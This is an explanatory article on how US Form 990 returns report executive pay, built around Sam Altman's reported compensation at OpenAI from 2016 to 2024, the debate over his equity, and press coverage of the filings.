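# Sam Altman's pay on OpenAI's Form 990 tax returns

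## What a nonprofit's Form 990 reports about its chief executive's pay

OpenAI's nonprofit reported no pay to Sam Altman, its chief executive, in any year from 2016 to 2024. From 2019, OpenAI's for-profit companies paid him at most about $66,000 a year before benefits.

Both facts come from Form 990, the yearly information return that most US tax-exempt organisations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a charity, and that charity still controls the business and files the form. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, keeps a public database of these returns, and its *Openai Inc* page has the pay rows for all nine years. The rows are easy to misread because each pay column has its own rules about what to include, and because the form may not give a dollar figure for an ownership share, which is often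 the most valuable thing a technology company gives its executives.

### Who files, and when the figures come out

The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) require a charity to file the full form if it has gross receipts of at least $200,000 or total assets of at least $500,000. Private foundations use a different form. OpenAI's nonprofit took in $11,728 in 2021 but held almost $20 million in assets, so it had to file the full form. Federal law requires both the IRS and the filer to make the return public, except for certain details about donors. The filer must keep each return available for three years.

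A year's pay becomes public about eleven months after the year ends. An organisation that reports on the calendar year must file by 15 May of the following year, but it can get an automatic six-month extension by submitting Form 8868. OpenAI has tended to use nearly all of that extension. An officer signed OpenAI's *Form 990* (2021), which covers 2020, on 15 November 2021. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2022 includes an extension request with 15 November 2023 as the new deadline. The 2023 return was signed on 13 November 2024, and the 2024 return on Monday 17 November 2025, because the 15th fell on a Saturday.

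### The pay table, column by column

Part VII, Section A lists the pay of everyone who served as an officer, director or trustee during the year, however little they earned. It therefore includes Altman even in years when all his pay figures are zero. It lists other staff only if they earned above a threshold, which is $150,000 for "key employees" with broad responsibility and $100,000 for the five highest-paid people outside those groups.

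Column A lists the person's name and title. Column B gives their estimated average weekly hours, with hours for the nonprofit above a dotted line and hours for related organisations below it. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, Altman's entry is 5 hours for the nonprofit and 35 for related organisations. Column C has checkboxes for the person's position, and the last three columns report their pay.

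**Column D** reports compensation from the nonprofit itself. For an employee, this is the larger of the amounts in two boxes on Form W-2, the wage statement that US employers issue each year. For directors and contractors, it is the fees on the equivalent 1099 forms. Column D has no minimum, so a zero there means the person received no reportable compensation from the nonprofit. For example, it lists $3,720 for Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's chief executive for ten days in November 2023.

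**Column E** applies the same measure to pay from related organisations, but the nonprofit may leave out any related organisation that paid the person less than $10,000 in the year. In the IRS's example, an officer receives $6,000, $15,000 and $50,000 from three related organisations, and the filer needs to report only $65,000. A person with a zero in this column could therefore have received a few thousand dollars from a related organisation, but is unlikely to have received a salary.

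**Column F** is an estimate of other compensation, such as health cover, employer pension contributions, and pay earned but not yet received. It combines amounts from the nonprofit and its related organisations, so readers can't tell from column F alone which of them provided a benefit. The nonprofit may leave out items below $10,000 here too, except retirement and health benefits, which count at any size.

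All three columns use the calendar year, even for organisations whose accounts run on some other cycle.

### Which companies count as "related"

In the IRS's *Exempt organization annual reporting requirements*, a related organisation is broadly a parent, a subsidiary or a sister body under common control. The founders formed OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and it applied to the IRS for charitable status in 2016. Its assets then included a $10 million loan from Altman, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024). The related-organisation category has mattered for OpenAI since 2019, when it created a for-profit under its control and most of the payroll moved there. For 2018, nobody has any pay listed in column E. For 2019, all nine of the listed staff other than Altman have pay in both columns D and E, as one would expect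 if their employer changed partway through the year.

Schedule R, an attachment to the return, names the companies. OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), the schedule for 2021, lists two related organisations, OpenAI LP and OpenAI LLC. A separate part lists OpenAI GP LLC, through which the nonprofit controlled the other two, as a "disregarded entity". Tax law treats such a wholly owned company as part of its owner, so any pay from OpenAI GP LLC would belong in column D and any pay from OpenAI LP in column E.

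OpenAI's Form 990 lists five related companies for 2023, including OpenAI Global LLC and OpenAI Holdings LLC, and twelve for 2024, including subsidiaries in Ireland, Japan, France and Singapore. Column E gives the total that all of them paid, without a breakdown by company. In October 2025, a public benefit corporation, a for-profit whose charter also commits it to a public purpose, became the parent of these companies, and the nonprofit was renamed OpenAI Foundation. The returns for 2016 to 2024 all describe the earlier structure.

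### One row worked through

Altman's own row never has an entry in column D, so a colleague's makes a better example. Chris Clark was the nonprofit's secretary and treasurer in 2023, and the return puts his week at 10 hours for the nonprofit and 30 for related organisations. His pay reads:

| Column | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| D | The nonprofit | $50,000 |
| E | Related organisations | $325,000 |
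| F | Benefits, from both together | $22,354 |
| Total | | $397,354 |

Anyone who looked only at column D would think Clark earned $50,000, about an eighth of the real total. Press reports on nonprofit pay sometimes quote one column and sometimes add two or three, so they can give several different "salaries" for one person from the same return.

Column D records pay under the nonprofit's name, but another organisation may have borne the cost. The 2023 column D total is $53,720, for Clark and Shear, yet the expense statement in the same return shows zero for officers' compensation. The likely reason is reimbursement. OpenAI noted that a related organisation had "paid or reimbursed" its officers' compensation, and OpenAI Global LLC reimbursed the nonprofit $535,966 for expenses that year.

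### When the nonprofit must give more detail

Clark's total was also high enough to require Schedule J, a second and fuller compensation table. It lists current officers and directors whose columns D, E and F together exceed $150,000, all key employees, and former officers whose pay was high enough to put them in Part VII. Schedule J splits reportable pay into base salary, bonus and other payments, separates deferred pay from untaxed benefits, and uses separate lines for pay from the nonprofit and from related organisations. Clark's entry shows that he had no bonus and that the whole $22,354 in column F was untaxed benefits from related organisations. The $10,000 exclusions do not apply to Schedule J, so a person's total can be higher there than in Part VII, as the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* points out.

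Altman's reported total has stayed below $150,000 every year, so it has never been high enough to require a separate row for him. The public filings give only three figures for his pay, with no breakdown.

In Part VI of the return, the filer reports whether independent people reviewed and approved the chief executive's compensation, using comparable salaries and keeping a record. For 2022, OpenAI described a committee of disinterested board members that used data on comparable pay. For 2023, it answered "No", as the IRS instructs filers to do when they did not themselves pay their chief executive. For 2024, it answered "Yes", with column D still at zero, and explained that the nonprofit's compensation committee had set and approved Altman's pay in a prior year.

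### Shares, options and profits interests

An executive's pay can include equity, which is an ownership share in a company or a right to part of its profits or value. Under IRS rules, the column of Form 990 where an equity award is reported depends on the stage the award has reached. An award "vests" when the recipient's right to it no longer depends on a further condition, usually staying in the job.

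| Event | When it enters the return | Part VII column | Schedule J column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company grants stock options | Year of grant | F | C (deferred pay) |
| Executive exercises the options | Year of exercise | D or E | B(iii) (other reportable pay) |
| Stock award not yet substantially vested | As the executive earns it | F | C (deferred pay) |
| Stock award substantially vests | Year of vesting | D or E | B(iii) (other reportable pay) |

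The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule J (Form 990)* (2024) use a cash example to explain the third line's timing. An executive will receive $50,000 after five years of service, starting on 1 July of the first year. The employer reports $5,000 of deferred pay for the first half-year and $10,000 for each of the next four years. In year six it pays the money and reports the full $50,000 as current pay, noting that $45,000 was reported earlier. Adding up a person's totals across several years can therefore count the same money twice. If the award depends on a performance target, the employer reports nothing until the executive meets the target, so a large conditional grant could exist for years with no amount in any column.

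OpenAI's for-profit mostly gave its people profits interests. A profits interest is a right to share in a partnership's future profits and growth, but not in the value it already has. If the partnership closed down and paid out its assets on the day of the grant, the holder would get nothing, so OpenAI gives these interests a liquidation value of $0 at grant, citing two IRS rulings. The grant itself would add nothing to columns D, E or F, even if the interest later became worth millions.

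On line 4c of Schedule J, a nonprofit reports, yes or no, whether anyone listed in its Part VII table took part in an equity-based pay arrangement at the nonprofit or a related organisation. The question covers people such as Altman who fall below the $150,000 mark. The IRS counts profits interests in a for-profit subsidiary as equity for this purpose. OpenAI answered "Yes" for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

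The explanations for those answers give the number of participants without naming them. According to OpenAI's 2022 return, the for-profit first granted profits interests in 2019, and nine people in the Part VII table took part that year, nine in 2020, six in 2021 and four in 2022. The next two returns each report three participants. The form itself calls for a list of the people, but under the IRS instructions a filer has to name only those who received a payment during the year.

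The counts suggest that Altman did not hold profits interests. Without Altman, the outside directors and Shear, the ProPublica rows list nine, nine, six, four, three and three paid staff, including former staff, which exactly matches the counts in all six years. The simplest explanation is that every listed member of staff except Altman held profits interests. This inference could be wrong, since the counts would also match if, for example, a paid outside director held an interest and one of the staff did not.

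### What never reaches the form

Part VII and Schedule J report an executive's pay for work, not what the executive owns. Once a share has vested and its value has been reported in column D or E, any later rise in its price is an investment gain and is not reported as pay. The same is true of shares an executive buys with their own money.

If a chief executive has money in a venture fund that buys a stake in the for-profit, the fund's investment alone does not make it a related organisation. The table includes pay from an unrelated organisation only when it is for work done for the nonprofit, which an investment return is not. The chief executive's indirect interest could therefore be worth far more than the salary in column E without changing any entry in the table.

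Schedule L, another attachment, covers certain loans, grants and business deals between a nonprofit and its insiders or companies they control. For 2023, OpenAI answered "No" to every question where a "Yes" would have required the schedule. Those questions concern the nonprofit's own dealings, so the answers would not reveal a chief executive's personal investments.

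## 2016 to 2023: the first returns and the Senate testimony

The titles and amounts listed for Altman each year come from ProPublica, and they match OpenAI's own returns for 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Title on the return | D: the nonprofit | E: related organisations | F: other compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Director | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2017 | Director | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
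| 2018 | Director, president | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2019 | Director, president | $0 | $24,143 | $3,957 | $28,100 |
| 2020 | Director, president | $0 | $55,108 | $8,472 | $63,580 |
| 2021 | Director, president, CEO | $0 | $58,333 | $8,459 | $66,792 |
| 2022 | Director, president, CEO | $0 | $62,400 | $11,146 | $73,546 |
| 2023 | Director, president, CEO | $0 | $64,957 | $11,044 | $76,001 |
| 2024 | Director, president, CEO | $0 | $65,638 | $48,036 | $113,674 |

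Altman's nine totals add up to $421,693. The nonprofit paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than four times that in 2016 alone. The rise in Altman's total for 2024 came almost entirely from column F.

### Why the pay starts in 2019

In 2016 and 2017 Altman was a director of the nonprofit, not a member of its staff. Neither he nor Elon Musk, a co-founder and major donor who also sat on the board, received any pay from it. Altman's job in those years was at Y Combinator, an accelerator that backs early-stage start-ups. He was its president from 2014 to 2019, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the transcript of a hearing at which he later testified.

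OpenAI paid some high salaries despite being a charity. For 2016 the nonprofit reported $1,900,000 in column D for Sutskever, about 17% of its spending that year, and $808,243 for Ian Goodfellow, a research scientist. Sutskever's figure fell to $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018. Altman's zeros therefore reflect his own position at OpenAI rather than a general policy of low pay.

Altman's reported pay of zero for 2018 is a little more surprising, because he was an officer by then. Early that year Musk proposed to take control of OpenAI and run it himself, and he left the board after Altman and the other founders refused. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) reports, based on the tax filings, that Altman added "president" to his title the same year. He was still running Y Combinator, which may be why he drew no salary.

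Altman's pay began after OpenAI created the for-profit. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, which by then employed most of its staff, and listed Altman as an employee of the new company and its chief executive. According to the returns, as the payroll moved, the nonprofit's spending on salaries and wages for staff other than its executives fell from $12.2 million in 2018 to $363,861 in 2020. The nonprofit had 11 employees in 2020 and two by 2022.

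Two colleagues' pay helps to date the move. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, each earned $175,000 from the nonprofit in 2018. For 2019, column D lists $29,167 for each of them, which is two months' pay at that rate. They therefore probably changed employer around the beginning of March 2019. Altman had no nonprofit salary to replace, and his pay begins in column E.

Altman was chief executive of OpenAI LP from March 2019, but the nonprofit listed him only as president on its returns for 2019 and 2020, and first added "CEO" on its return for 2021. OpenAI reported that he worked 10 hours a week for the nonprofit and 30 for related organisations in 2020, and 5 and 35 hours respectively in 2022.

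### A salary close to California's legal minimum

From 2020 onwards, Altman's column E figure stays very close to the lowest salary that a Californian employer can pay a full-time employee who is exempt from overtime pay. The California Department of Industrial Relations calculates this minimum by doubling the state's hourly minimum wage, then multiplying by 40 hours a week and 52 weeks a year. Exempt employees must also meet other conditions.

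For 2022 the calculation is $15 × 2 × 40 × 52 = $62,400, which exactly matches Altman's column E figure for that year.

The hourly rates for 2020 to 2022 in the next table come from the California Department of Industrial Relations' *2017-2023 $15 Minimum Wage Phase in Requirement Frequently Asked Questions*. They apply to employers with 26 or more staff, and OpenAI LP had around 100 when it launched. The California Farm Bureau's yearly list of the resulting minimum salaries matches the formula in every year.

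| Year | State minimum wage | Minimum exempt salary | Altman, column E | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $13.00 | $54,080 | $55,108 | +$1,028 |
| 2021 | $14.00 | $58,240 | $58,333 | +$93 |
| 2022 | $15.00 | $62,400 | $62,400 | $0 |
| 2023 | $15.50 | $64,480 | $64,957 | +$477 |
| 2024 | $16.00 | $66,560 | $65,638 | −$922 |

The gap is under 2% in every year. Brockman's 2020 row adds some support, since his column E figure was also $55,108. Two people with different jobs are more likely to receive identical pay under a common rule than through separate negotiations.

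The match is not perfect. Altman's 2024 figure is $922 below the minimum, which should not happen if OpenAI pays him exactly the minimum. This need not mean that OpenAI underpaid him, because the W-2 wages in column E can differ from his agreed salary. For example, pay dates near the end of the year can shift some wages into the next one, and W-2 wages leave out certain pre-tax deductions. But these factors could explain almost any small gap, so they don't strengthen the inference that OpenAI pays him the minimum.

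The near match in 2021 could also be a coincidence, since someone on $70,000 a year would earn $58,333 in ten months. The 2019 figure can't be used to test the idea. Altman's $24,143 is about 25 weeks' pay at that year's minimum of $49,920, which would fit a start in early July, but OpenAI had named him chief executive of OpenAI LP in March.

The link to the overtime rule is therefore an inference from the arithmetic, though the exact figure for 2022 supports it fairly well. Altman has referred to a different minimum, saying that he gets paid "whatever the minimum for health insurance is", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Received $76,001 in Pay Last Year, Filing Shows* (2024). He might have meant the lowest salary for a full-time exempt employee, if OpenAI gave health cover to full-time staff and wanted to pay him no more than it had to.

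In its return for 2021, OpenAI described the same committee review of Altman's pay as in its return for 2022. Such a review mainly guards against paying an executive too much, so it is compatible with a salary at the legal minimum but does not show that OpenAI set his pay on that basis.

### What Altman told the Senate

Altman described his pay under oath on 16 May 2023, at a hearing on AI regulation before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, swore in the witnesses before Altman's opening statement, according to the committee's transcript.

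Money came up when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana questioned the witnesses. Kennedy asked each of them which rules they would introduce, and Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

Shortly afterwards Kennedy asked, "You make a lot of money, do you?" Altman answered, "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy asked, "Really?" and Altman said yes. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman said he was doing the work because he loved it.

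The latest public return against which the pay claim could be checked that day was the 2021 return, which OpenAI submitted on 15 November 2022. It listed $58,333 in reportable compensation and $8,459 in other compensation for Altman.

"Enough for health insurance" makes more sense as a loose description of a minimal salary with health cover than as a literal claim, which would understate Altman's reportable pay of nearly seven times the value of all his reported benefits. The return supports the looser description. His total of $66,792 was the lowest among the nine people on the list who received anything. Sutskever received $294,947, and Will Hurd, an outside director with no staff job, received $67,433.

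Kennedy asked whether Altman made a lot of money, but Altman replied only about what he received from OpenAI. Altman was already very wealthy from investments in start-ups, as Semafor had reported two months earlier. A Form 990 has no place for income from such investments, so it can't show whether he made a lot of money overall.

The statement about equity mattered far more financially. OpenAI's valuation was about $27 billion in mid-2023, so a 1% stake would have been worth around $270 million on paper, about 4,000 times Altman's total pay for 2021. The statement was also much harder to check, because the returns contain only indirect evidence, in the profits-interest counts.

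Kennedy did not ask about indirect interests, and Altman did not mention any in the exchange. Five weeks later, on 22 June 2023, he acknowledged one at a Bloomberg technology conference. Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* that Altman's only prospect of financial gain was an "immaterial" amount through Y Combinator. Whether "no equity" had been a complete answer was later disputed.

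### Why he held no equity

Altman had held no equity in OpenAI's for-profit since its creation in 2019. This was unusual because a chief executive who accepts a token salary normally has a large shareholding, and OpenAI LP was offering its other employees what OpenAI called "startup-like equity". Semafor's sources said he chose this because he did not need the money and believed that having no ownership interest would help him stay aligned with the original mission. The decision put off some potential investors, who worried that he saw no upside in the project.

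At the June conference, Altman said he had initially chosen to hold no stake so that a majority of the nonprofit's directors would remain independent of the company. OpenAI had announced in 2019 that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in OpenAI LP at any one time.

That rule did not clearly prevent Altman from taking equity. The board had eight members in March 2019, so three could hold stakes and still be a minority. Judging by the counts of profits interests, Brockman and Sutskever probably held stakes, which left room for one more director. But the charitable foundation of another director, Reid Hoffman, was an investor in OpenAI LP. If OpenAI counted that as Hoffman's stake, giving Altman one would have meant that four of the eight directors held stakes.

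Equity would also have reduced Altman's power as a director. Under the same rules, only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including decisions about payouts. Because he held no equity, Altman could vote on them even though he ran the company.

Altman's lack of equity did not make him an independent director for tax purposes. In its return for 2022, OpenAI reported nine voting directors, six of them independent. The other three were presumably Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the only directors on its staff. A board could therefore satisfy OpenAI's own rule about financial stakes but have fewer independent members under the IRS's definition.

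Altman also had a more personal explanation. Robison quoted him as saying that he had "enough money", an idea he found hard to get across to other people, and that he still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job, such as having an impact, being in the room for interesting conversations and leading an interesting life. Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, had given the *New York Times* two explanations in March: people often do such work once they have enough money, and Altman "likes power".

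Altman was asked about his lack of equity so often that he said he had wondered about taking a single share so he would never have to answer the question again. His wealth and his enjoyment of the job explain why he could do without equity, but they gave him no reason to turn it down if the board offered it. The argument about board independence did give him a reason, but it depended on a rule that OpenAI had written for itself. When OpenAI announced the rule, it said it might update the structure as the world changed.

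## Late 2024: talk of an equity grant and the $76,001 figure

Altman's main reason for holding no equity was that the nonprofit's board controlled the company and needed a majority of directors without a stake. On 25 September 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024) first reported that OpenAI was planning to end that control, citing people familiar with the plan. Under the plan, OpenAI's core business would become a for-profit benefit corporation, the nonprofit would keep a minority stake, and Altman would receive equity for the first time, though Reuters could not establish how much.

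Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discusses Giving Altman 7% Stake in For-Profit Shift* (2024), dated 26 September, put the stake under discussion at 7%, again citing unnamed sources. According to the full article, which The Irish Times (2024) also carried, the stake was still under negotiation and might change or never materialise. OpenAI was then trying to raise $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion.

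At that valuation of $150 billion, the 7% stake would have been worth $10.5 billion, as Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024) calculated for Fortune in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*. That is about 138,000 times Altman's total reported pay for 2023. The valuation was provisional because OpenAI had not yet closed the funding round. OpenAI went on to raise $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, according to the technology site TechSpot. A 7% stake would then have been worth about $11 billion.

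Smith (2024), in *Sam Altman could be in for a massive payday*, put Altman's wealth at between $1 billion and $2 billion, using estimates by Forbes and Bloomberg that left out OpenAI. The stake would have been worth at least five times the rest of his wealth.

### Why investors wanted him to own shares

Investors usually want a chief executive to gain when the company's value rises and lose when it falls. Goldman and colleagues quoted a venture capitalist, Karthee Madasamy, who said it was unusual that Altman did not already have equity. He thought a founder in Altman's position would typically still hold 7% or more. Jody Thelander, who runs a pay consultancy, put the median stake at around 6.5% for male founders whose companies had raised more than $90 million.

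These comparisons make a 7% stake look ordinary in size, but they are less useful for judging its value. Founders normally get their shares at the start, when the shares may well end up worthless. Altman would have received his when investors already valued the company at $150 billion.

He had also spent years telling people that he owned no part of OpenAI. A former OpenAI employee told Goldman and colleagues that, because of this, the "optics are really difficult." The former employee guessed that Altman would wait for the new structure to settle, then let the board and shareholders propose a stake for him.

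### What Altman and the board said

Altman responded at a video meeting with staff on Thursday 26 September. He said it was "just not true" that he would receive a "giant equity stake", and added, "There are no current plans here." This account comes from an unnamed person at the meeting, quoted by CNBC in a report that NBC Boston republished as *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive*. Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, acknowledged that investors had raised concerns about his lack of equity.

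Quartz, citing the technology publication The Information, reported that Altman called the 7% figure "ludicrous" and too high. He therefore objected at least partly to the size of the stake, and his reported words did not rule out a smaller or later one.

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, confirmed in a statement to several outlets that the board had discussed whether giving Altman equity would benefit the company and its mission. But he said that "no specific figures have been discussed nor have any decisions been made".

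All sides agreed that OpenAI had discussed an equity grant, but they disagreed about whether anyone had discussed its size. Taylor was describing the board's discussions, and Bloomberg's sources were describing negotiations at the company more broadly. The two accounts could both be accurate if executives, investors or lawyers had talked about 7% without taking it to the board.

There is little evidence that anyone had decided on a grant. Reuters' sources said that Altman "will" receive equity, but also that lawyers and shareholders were still working out the plan, which needed approval from the nonprofit's nine directors. Altman's listed pay for 2024 includes nothing close to $10.5 billion, which fits with Taylor's denial, although a grant that depended on future targets might not have been listed.

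### The 2023 return reaches the press

Altman signed the nonprofit's 2023 return on 13 November 2024, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was correct to the best of his knowledge. Bloomberg reported on the return on 20 November.

Bloomberg Law's article opened by reporting that Altman received $76,001 in 2023, had repeatedly said he owned no equity in OpenAI, and was worth at least $2 billion. Most later coverage repeated these three facts. Fortune republished the article in full, so its version is not an independent report.

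The pay figure comes from the tax return. The claim that Altman had no equity rests on his own statements, and the return has no line that required him to confirm it. The $2 billion is an outside estimate, and such estimates varied widely. In September, Smith had cited a Business Insider report that Altman's holdings in more than 400 companies were worth over $2.8 billion. In December, NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes $76,000 a year, doesn't own any equity*, a republished CNBC article, used a Forbes estimate of $1.1 billion.

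Bloomberg called the pay "modest" and warned that some executives might have received much more than the return showed. Davies concluded in the Euronews article *Why was OpenAI CEO Sam Altman only paid just over €70,000* that Altman makes most of his money from investments such as Reddit, Airbnb and Stripe. TechSpot said he hardly needed the money.

CNBC presented Altman's low pay as a choice to do work he loved, and he explained it the same way. At the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit in December, he called the job his "childhood dream job". He also said he now wished he had taken a little equity.

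Several of the articles also mentioned the September talks. The return covers only calendar year 2023, so it could not include them.

### Checking the coverage against the return

The $76,001 is the sum of $64,957 in column E and $11,044 in column F. The nonprofit paid none of the $64,957. Column F can include benefits from either the nonprofit or the for-profit, but the nonprofit recorded no spending on pensions or other employee benefits that year, so the for-profit almost certainly paid for those too. Altman's total rose by $2,455 from 2022 because the column E amount increased, while his benefits fell by $102.

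Some of the coverage contained errors that are easy to check:

| Outlet or author | Claim | What the returns show |
|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | Altman received $76,001 in 2022 | $73,546 in 2022 and $76,001 in 2023 |
| TechSpot | Sutskever had the highest salary, at $322,201 | Clark's total was higher, at $397,354 |
| TechSpot | Clark came second, also with $322,201 | $397,354 |
| Davies | OpenAI closed its nonprofit in 2023 | The nonprofit still existed and filed the return |
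| Davies | The nonprofit "received" $21 million of net assets | It held $21.1 million at year-end; its revenue was $5.4 million |
| NBC Connecticut | Altman took a $76,001 salary | $64,957 in reportable pay and $11,044 in other compensation |

TechSpot gave the correct years for Altman's pay in its second paragraph, so the first error was probably a slip. The table for 2023 also doesn't support TechSpot's claim that Sutskever's pay was the company's highest salary, because it lists only the nonprofit's officers and directors. OpenAI's for-profit had hundreds of other employees, some of whom may have earned more. Bloomberg was more careful, describing Sutskever as "one of the highest paid officers listed on the form".

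Davies also described Altman as "an OpenAI investor" who says he owns no equity, without explaining how both could be true. The explanation may be the small indirect interest through Y Combinator that Altman had acknowledged in June 2023.

### Emmett Shear's $3,720

Shear, the interim chief executive, is the only person with the title of chief executive whom the nonprofit has ever reported paying. His $3,720 is in column D. OpenAI reported that he worked 40 hours a week for the nonprofit and none for related organisations, and that Altman worked 5 hours a week for the nonprofit and 35 for related organisations in the same year.

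Bloomberg noted that Shear appeared to have led OpenAI for about three days, but the return lists his term as 19 to 29 November. Bloomberg divided his pay by those 11 days to get $338.18 a day. At that rate he would have earned about $123,000 in a year, well above Altman's total.

Three weeks' pay at California's minimum salary for exempt employees fits better. In 2023 that minimum was $64,480 a year, or $1,240 a week, so three weeks comes to exactly $3,720. Shear's term began on a Sunday and ended on a Wednesday, touching three Monday-to-Sunday weeks, and OpenAI may have paid him the minimum for each. This is an inference from arithmetic, but an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it strengthens the case that OpenAI also based Altman's salary on the legal minimum.

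### Does the return leave out equity?

Bloomberg cautioned that the filing "does not include any equity-based compensation" that the named officers might have received. That is too broad for Form 990 in general, because filers must report stock options and vested shares in the pay columns. It was right in practice for OpenAI, because the for-profit gave its staff profits interests, which count as $0 on the return when granted.

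The return discloses that three people in the table held such awards in 2023, without naming them, and that vesting generally depended on staying in the job for a period. If OpenAI followed the IRS rule on naming recipients, none of the three received a payment that year.

Brockman was probably one of the three. His total pay for 2023 was $85,184, about $9,000 more than Altman's. If he held profits interests, two men with similar modest pay had very different financial stakes in OpenAI. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from the $76,001 figure about whether Altman owned equity.

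Bloomberg also noted that the filing does not disclose venture capitalists' investments in the for-profit, so it would omit any indirect interest Altman held through a fund.

### Why the nonprofit recorded no cost for its officers

The nonprofit recorded no expense for the $53,720 it paid Clark and Shear, perhaps because the for-profit reimbursed it. Other entries in the return support this explanation. The nonprofit reported two employees for the year but zero for other wages and for payroll taxes. It also listed $62,675 for sharing paid employees with OpenAI Global LLC, which would be enough to cover both people's pay. The return does not explain the remaining $8,955.

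OpenAI seems to have treated its property the same way. The nonprofit leased facilities or other assets worth $2,426,005 to OpenAI Global LLC, but reported no rental income or occupancy costs. Most likely, it left out both the costs it passed on to the for-profit and the money it got back for them.

The zero was unusual, since ProPublica lists $58,226 in executive compensation expenses for 2022 and $12,933 for 2024. The 2024 figure equals Clark's column D pay for that year.

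### The "No" on independent review

On its Form 990 for 2023, OpenAI answered "No" on line 15a, which covers independent review of the chief executive's pay, and on line 15b, which covers the same review for its other officers. Read alone, these answers suggest that nobody independent had checked what Altman earned.

OpenAI explained this in Schedule O, the part of the return for written notes, using the phrase "paid or reimbursed by a related organization" for both Altman and Shear. The for-profit must have paid Altman directly, because he had nothing in column D. Shear's pay was in that column, so the nonprofit paid him and the for-profit presumably reimbursed the nonprofit.

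Because the for-profit paid Altman, the IRS instructions called for a "No" whether or not anyone there had reviewed his pay in 2023. The returns for 2022 and 2024 both describe committee approval, so the "No" is weak evidence that his pay went without independent review.

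## 2025 and 2026: the restructuring, a higher figure and questions in court

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and Altman received no shares from it. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman to Receive No Stake in OpenAI’s New Structure* (2025) reported this on 28 October, citing Reuters. A year earlier, Reuters' sources had said he would receive equity.

Under OpenAI's 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business. In the final version, the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit kept control (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The nonprofit held a stake of about 26% and rights to further shares.

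Altman's main argument for holding no equity therefore still applied, because it concerned the independence of a board that controlled the company. But the reports covered only the restructuring and did not rule out a later grant. Such a grant could also be worth more than one under the old structure, because OpenAI has since removed the caps on how much investors and employees could earn.

### The rise to $113,674

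Altman signed the nonprofit's 2024 return on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring. It listed his total pay as $113,674, about 50% more than the previous public figure of $76,001, which Fortune was still using in August 2025.

| Column | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: the nonprofit | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| E: related organisations | $64,957 | $65,638 | +$681 |
| F: other compensation | $11,044 | $48,036 | +$36,992 |
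| Total | $76,001 | $113,674 | +$37,673 |

Altman's reportable pay rose by 1%, while the estimated value of his benefits more than quadrupled, so it would be misleading to call this a 50% pay rise.

OpenAI did not have to itemise the $48,036, because Altman's total was still below $150,000. It did break down the pay of Clark, Brockman and Sutskever in Schedule J, and all of their other compensation was untaxed benefits, with no deferred pay. Altman's was probably similar. Clark's benefits also rose, from $22,354 to $36,604, so higher benefit costs across the company may explain part of Altman's increase, but probably not all of it, since his increase was more than twice as large as Clark's.

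Equity is an unlikely explanation, because the only equity awards OpenAI disclosed for 2024 were profits interests, which add nothing to column F when they are granted.

Even after the increase, Altman's total was the tenth highest of the twelve people in the table. The for-profit paid Lawrence Summers, an outside director, $143,702, and paid three other outside directors $140,000 each. The return lists them as working five hours a week and Altman as working 40. In column E alone, only Zico Kolter, another outside director, received less than Altman.

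### From "No" to "Yes" on independent review

OpenAI changed its answer on line 15a, about independent review of the chief executive's pay, from "No" for 2023 to "Yes" for 2024, but the notes to the return suggest that oversight had changed little.

OpenAI wrote in Schedule J that the committee approval dated from a "prior year", which it did not name, and in Schedule O that a related organisation had paid Altman. Both points were probably true for 2023 as well. The for-profit paid him in both years, so the earlier answer of "No" arguably fits the IRS instructions better.

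The "Yes" is therefore evidence of an earlier approval, but it does not show that the committee reviewed Altman's pay again in 2024 or considered the jump in his benefits.

OpenAI still answered "No" on line 15b, which covers the other officers. It explained that a related organisation had set Clark's pay under its standard practices, and that the nonprofit had paid a "modest portion" of it based on a conservative estimate of his time.

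### Musk's lawyer raises the Senate answer

Altman's finances came up in court in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the restructuring, and the removal of both men from their jobs, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

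On 12 May, Altman told the jury in Oakland, California, that he had given the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and had later given early employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that". The $3.75 million is about nine times the total pay the returns list for him from 2016 to 2024.

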